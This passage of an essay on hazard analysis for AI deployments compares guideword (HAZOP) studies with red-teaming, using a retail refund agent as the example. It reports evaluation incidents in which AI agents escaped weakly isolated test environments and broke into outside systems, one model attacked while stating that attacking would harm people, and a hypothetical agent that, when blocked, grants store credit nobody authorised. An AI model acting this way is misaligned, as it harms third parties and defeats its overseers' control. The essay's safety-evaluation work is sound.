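A generous marker could credit the team with all six contributors, while a strict one could credit it with only the first three. Validity would be 100% or 50% on the same evidence, so the exercise is better for finding useful questions than for producing a score.

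The main safeguard questions are what limits the agent's outgoing connections and who can stop a run in progress. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring and contained the incident within about an hour, but the actions had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

The behaviour would have been much harder to foresee. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. A workshop participant who had asked the model that question beforehand would have been falsely reassured.

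### Isolation that did not isolate

In OpenAI's July evaluation, unlike AISI's, the designers meant to keep the agents off the open internet. The models got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, emphasizes the configuration, in which safety filters were off and the network isolation was weaker than the designers assumed.

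Once a team has listed isolation as an attribute, it can easily identify NO isolation and LESS isolation as deviations. The team then asks who has checked the isolation from inside the test environment since the set-up last changed, and what would raise an alarm if it failed. According to Lorica, nobody appears to have noticed the breach for days. A workshop team could not have predicted which flaw the models would exploit, since it was reportedly unknown at the time, but the team could have asked for a second barrier that didn't depend on the first.

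*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents with a similar cause at Anthropic. In four evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. If the same simple deviation contributed to serious incidents at two leading developers, a short guideword study of a test environment seems worthwhile.

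Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which the company believed the model could have had internet access. It missed a set of runs that also had access, one of which contained the fourth incident. A later scan started from about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new software safeguard. If an agent unexpectedly obtains internet access, the software blocks the agent, ends the task and alerts a person.

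### The advantage of hindsight

Choosing the right guideword is easy once the accident is public. Before the event, a team would have had perhaps a hundred other deviations on the same worksheet and no way to tell which one mattered. It might also have recorded the right deviation and done nothing about it, as happened before the ExxonMobil refinery explosion. AISI's staff test such models professionally, yet what the agents did was more severe than they had anticipated. In a workshop, the same people could have considered "the agent contacts outsiders" and dismissed it as not credible.

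The choice of cases also favours guidewords. Evaluations that go well don't get published reports, so the cases leave out those where a worksheet would have produced needless precautions. A fairer exercise would take several past tests, some with incidents and some without, and give detailed documents for each to a team that didn't know what had happened. The team would then write a worksheet for each test. Public reports often lack enough detail for this. Anthropic left out details of its October cases to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems, and because the organisations asked it to.

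The tests revealed behaviour that no workshop had predicted, so the incidents do not show that workshops are better than tests. However, a workshop could have limited what the tests were able to affect. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) similarly wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Combining the two methods

The retailer should therefore study the test environment as a node before anyone attacks the refund agent. The team can spend an hour asking whether the agent could email a real customer or send a refund through the live payment system, who is watching the test, and whether they can stop it.

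The main guideword study comes next, while the design can still change. Each remaining row then needs a fact looked up, a safeguard or a test. For a test, the team writes down the starting situation, what the customer does, what the agent should do and what the testers must log. If 40 of the 75 rows concern the agent's behaviour and each gets 50 conversations, that makes 2,000 conversations, or about 400 hours at the pace of STAR's human testers, so software will have to play most of the customers. People can take the rows where a simulated customer is least convincing, such as the one about distress.

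The red team should keep part of its time, perhaps a third, for attacks it chooses itself. If it only works through the worksheet, it will miss whatever the worksheet leaves out, much as STAR's testers largely missed bad advice.

The testers then report failures to the guideword team. Suppose a tester finds that when the payment system refuses a refund, the agent gives the customer store credit instead, which nobody authorised. The worksheet had no row for this. The team could add an attribute, "what the agent does when it is blocked", and keep the standard guidewords rather than add a new one such as "workaround". OTHER THAN, applied to this attribute, covers the store credit. The team should also try the attribute at the other nodes, asking whether the agent answers from memory if the policy page doesn't load, or tries to settle the injury claim itself if the handover queue is full. One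 failed test can produce several new rows this way, and some of them will become tests.

After the July incidents, and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI similarly tested whether the model would make the same kind of unauthorised attack. It ran the test in an environment that a language model simulated entirely, so that no action could reach a real person. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

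The combined record should include what nobody tested. A few rows for the refund agent, with invented results, might look like this.

| Deviation | Check | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels the rest of the order | 50 simulated conversations | No failures | The true rate could still be nearly 6% |
| Two conversations each trigger a refund | A developer sent the same refund twice | The payment system rejected the second | Whether the backup payment system does the same |
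| A distressed customer never reaches a person | 20 conversations with staff playing the customer | The agent missed three | Whether the fix works with real customers |
| An urgent case waits all weekend | The manager read the rota | Nobody was on duty | Whether the new weekend shift can cope with a product recall |
| The agent misreads a message in Spanish | None | None | Everything |

The last row is the most useful for the manager who approves the launch. A red-teaming report would normally leave it out, and an ordinary HAZOP worksheet would list the deviation but not show that nobody had followed it up. The manager can pay for the test, restrict the agent to English or knowingly accept the risk.

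### A fair trial

A moderately large company could test whether the combined method is worth the effort for its own product. The trial needs a copy of the deployment with invented customers and no connection to real payments. It also needs at least two guideword teams and two red teams, because with only one of each, any difference in results could be due to the people rather than the methods. Two more groups should discuss the deployment freely, without guidewords or access to the running agent, to show how much the guidewords contribute.

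Each of the six teams gets 60 person-hours, including preparation, for a total of 360. Every team also gets the same documents and a customer service employee, because otherwise the trial may only measure which teams happened to know about the weekend rota. The researchers should record spending on computing as well, since a red team can run thousands of automated conversations that add to its costs but take little of its members' time.

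The teams hand in their lists before seeing anyone else's. Someone outside the trial then rewrites every entry in the same format, stating what triggers the problem, what goes wrong and who is harmed, and removes success rates and guidewords, which would reveal where an entry came from. Two judges match the entries independently, using rules for partial matches set in advance, and report how often they agreed. Matching needs as much care as searching for problems, because a few disputed matches could have changed the defence project's estimate considerably.

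If the teams were compared only by the number of entries on their lists, a guideword team could score well by including implausible failures, and a red team could do so by rewording one attack many times. A separate group should therefore check which entries could really happen in the deployment, by running the agent or inspecting its settings, and customers should help judge how serious those entries are.

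The company then launches the product and records incidents, complaints and near misses for a year. Someone who hasn't seen the lists writes down what contributed to each, and the judges check which teams had anticipated it. This is the most valuable part of the trial, but it is biased. The company will fix the hazards the teams found, so the incidents that still happen will mostly be ones that everybody missed. Counting how often new safeguards stop something helps to correct this. If the payment system rejects a duplicate refund, the team that asked for that check gets the credit.

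One product probably won't have enough incidents to show which method is better. Suppose there are 20 incidents in the year, and the guideword teams anticipated 12 of them and the red teams eight. If both anticipated the same five, then only the guideword teams anticipated another seven, and only the red teams another three. Even if the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur by chance about a third of the time. Several companies would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

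### Why the estimate comes out too high

The researchers will also want to know how many hazards no team found, and the capture-recapture formula is a tempting way to estimate this. Suppose one guideword team finds 30 hazards and one red team finds 24, with eight in common. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 8 = 46 different hazards. The formula estimates a total of 30 × 24 / 8 = 90, which implies that both teams missed 44.

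That alarming conclusion is probably wrong, since the overlap is small partly because the teams looked in different places. The invented figures below show how a deployment with only 56 hazards could produce the same lists.

| | Outside the model | In the model's behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Found by the guideword team | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Found by the red team | 4 | 20 | 24 |
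| Found by both | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Found by at least one | 25 | 21 | 46 |

Only ten hazards remain, not 44. If one team finds only staffing and permission problems and the other finds only bad replies, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no finite answer, even if each team has found every hazard of its own kind.

Estimating the two kinds separately solves the problem in this example, giving 24 × 4 / 3 = 32 hazards outside the model and 6 × 20 / 5 = 24 in its behaviour. But the first estimate depends on only three matches. Two matches would raise it to 48, and four would lower it to 24, which would mean the teams had already found every hazard outside the model. Obvious hazards also pull the estimate down, as they do when two similar teams search, so the researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

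With two teams for each method, they can avoid most of this by comparing teams that used the same method. The overlap between the two guideword teams' findings gives an estimate, probably a low one, of how many hazards guidewords can find, and the overlap between the two red teams' findings does the same for attacks. They can then list by name the hazards that only one method found, which is more useful to the retailer than an estimated total.
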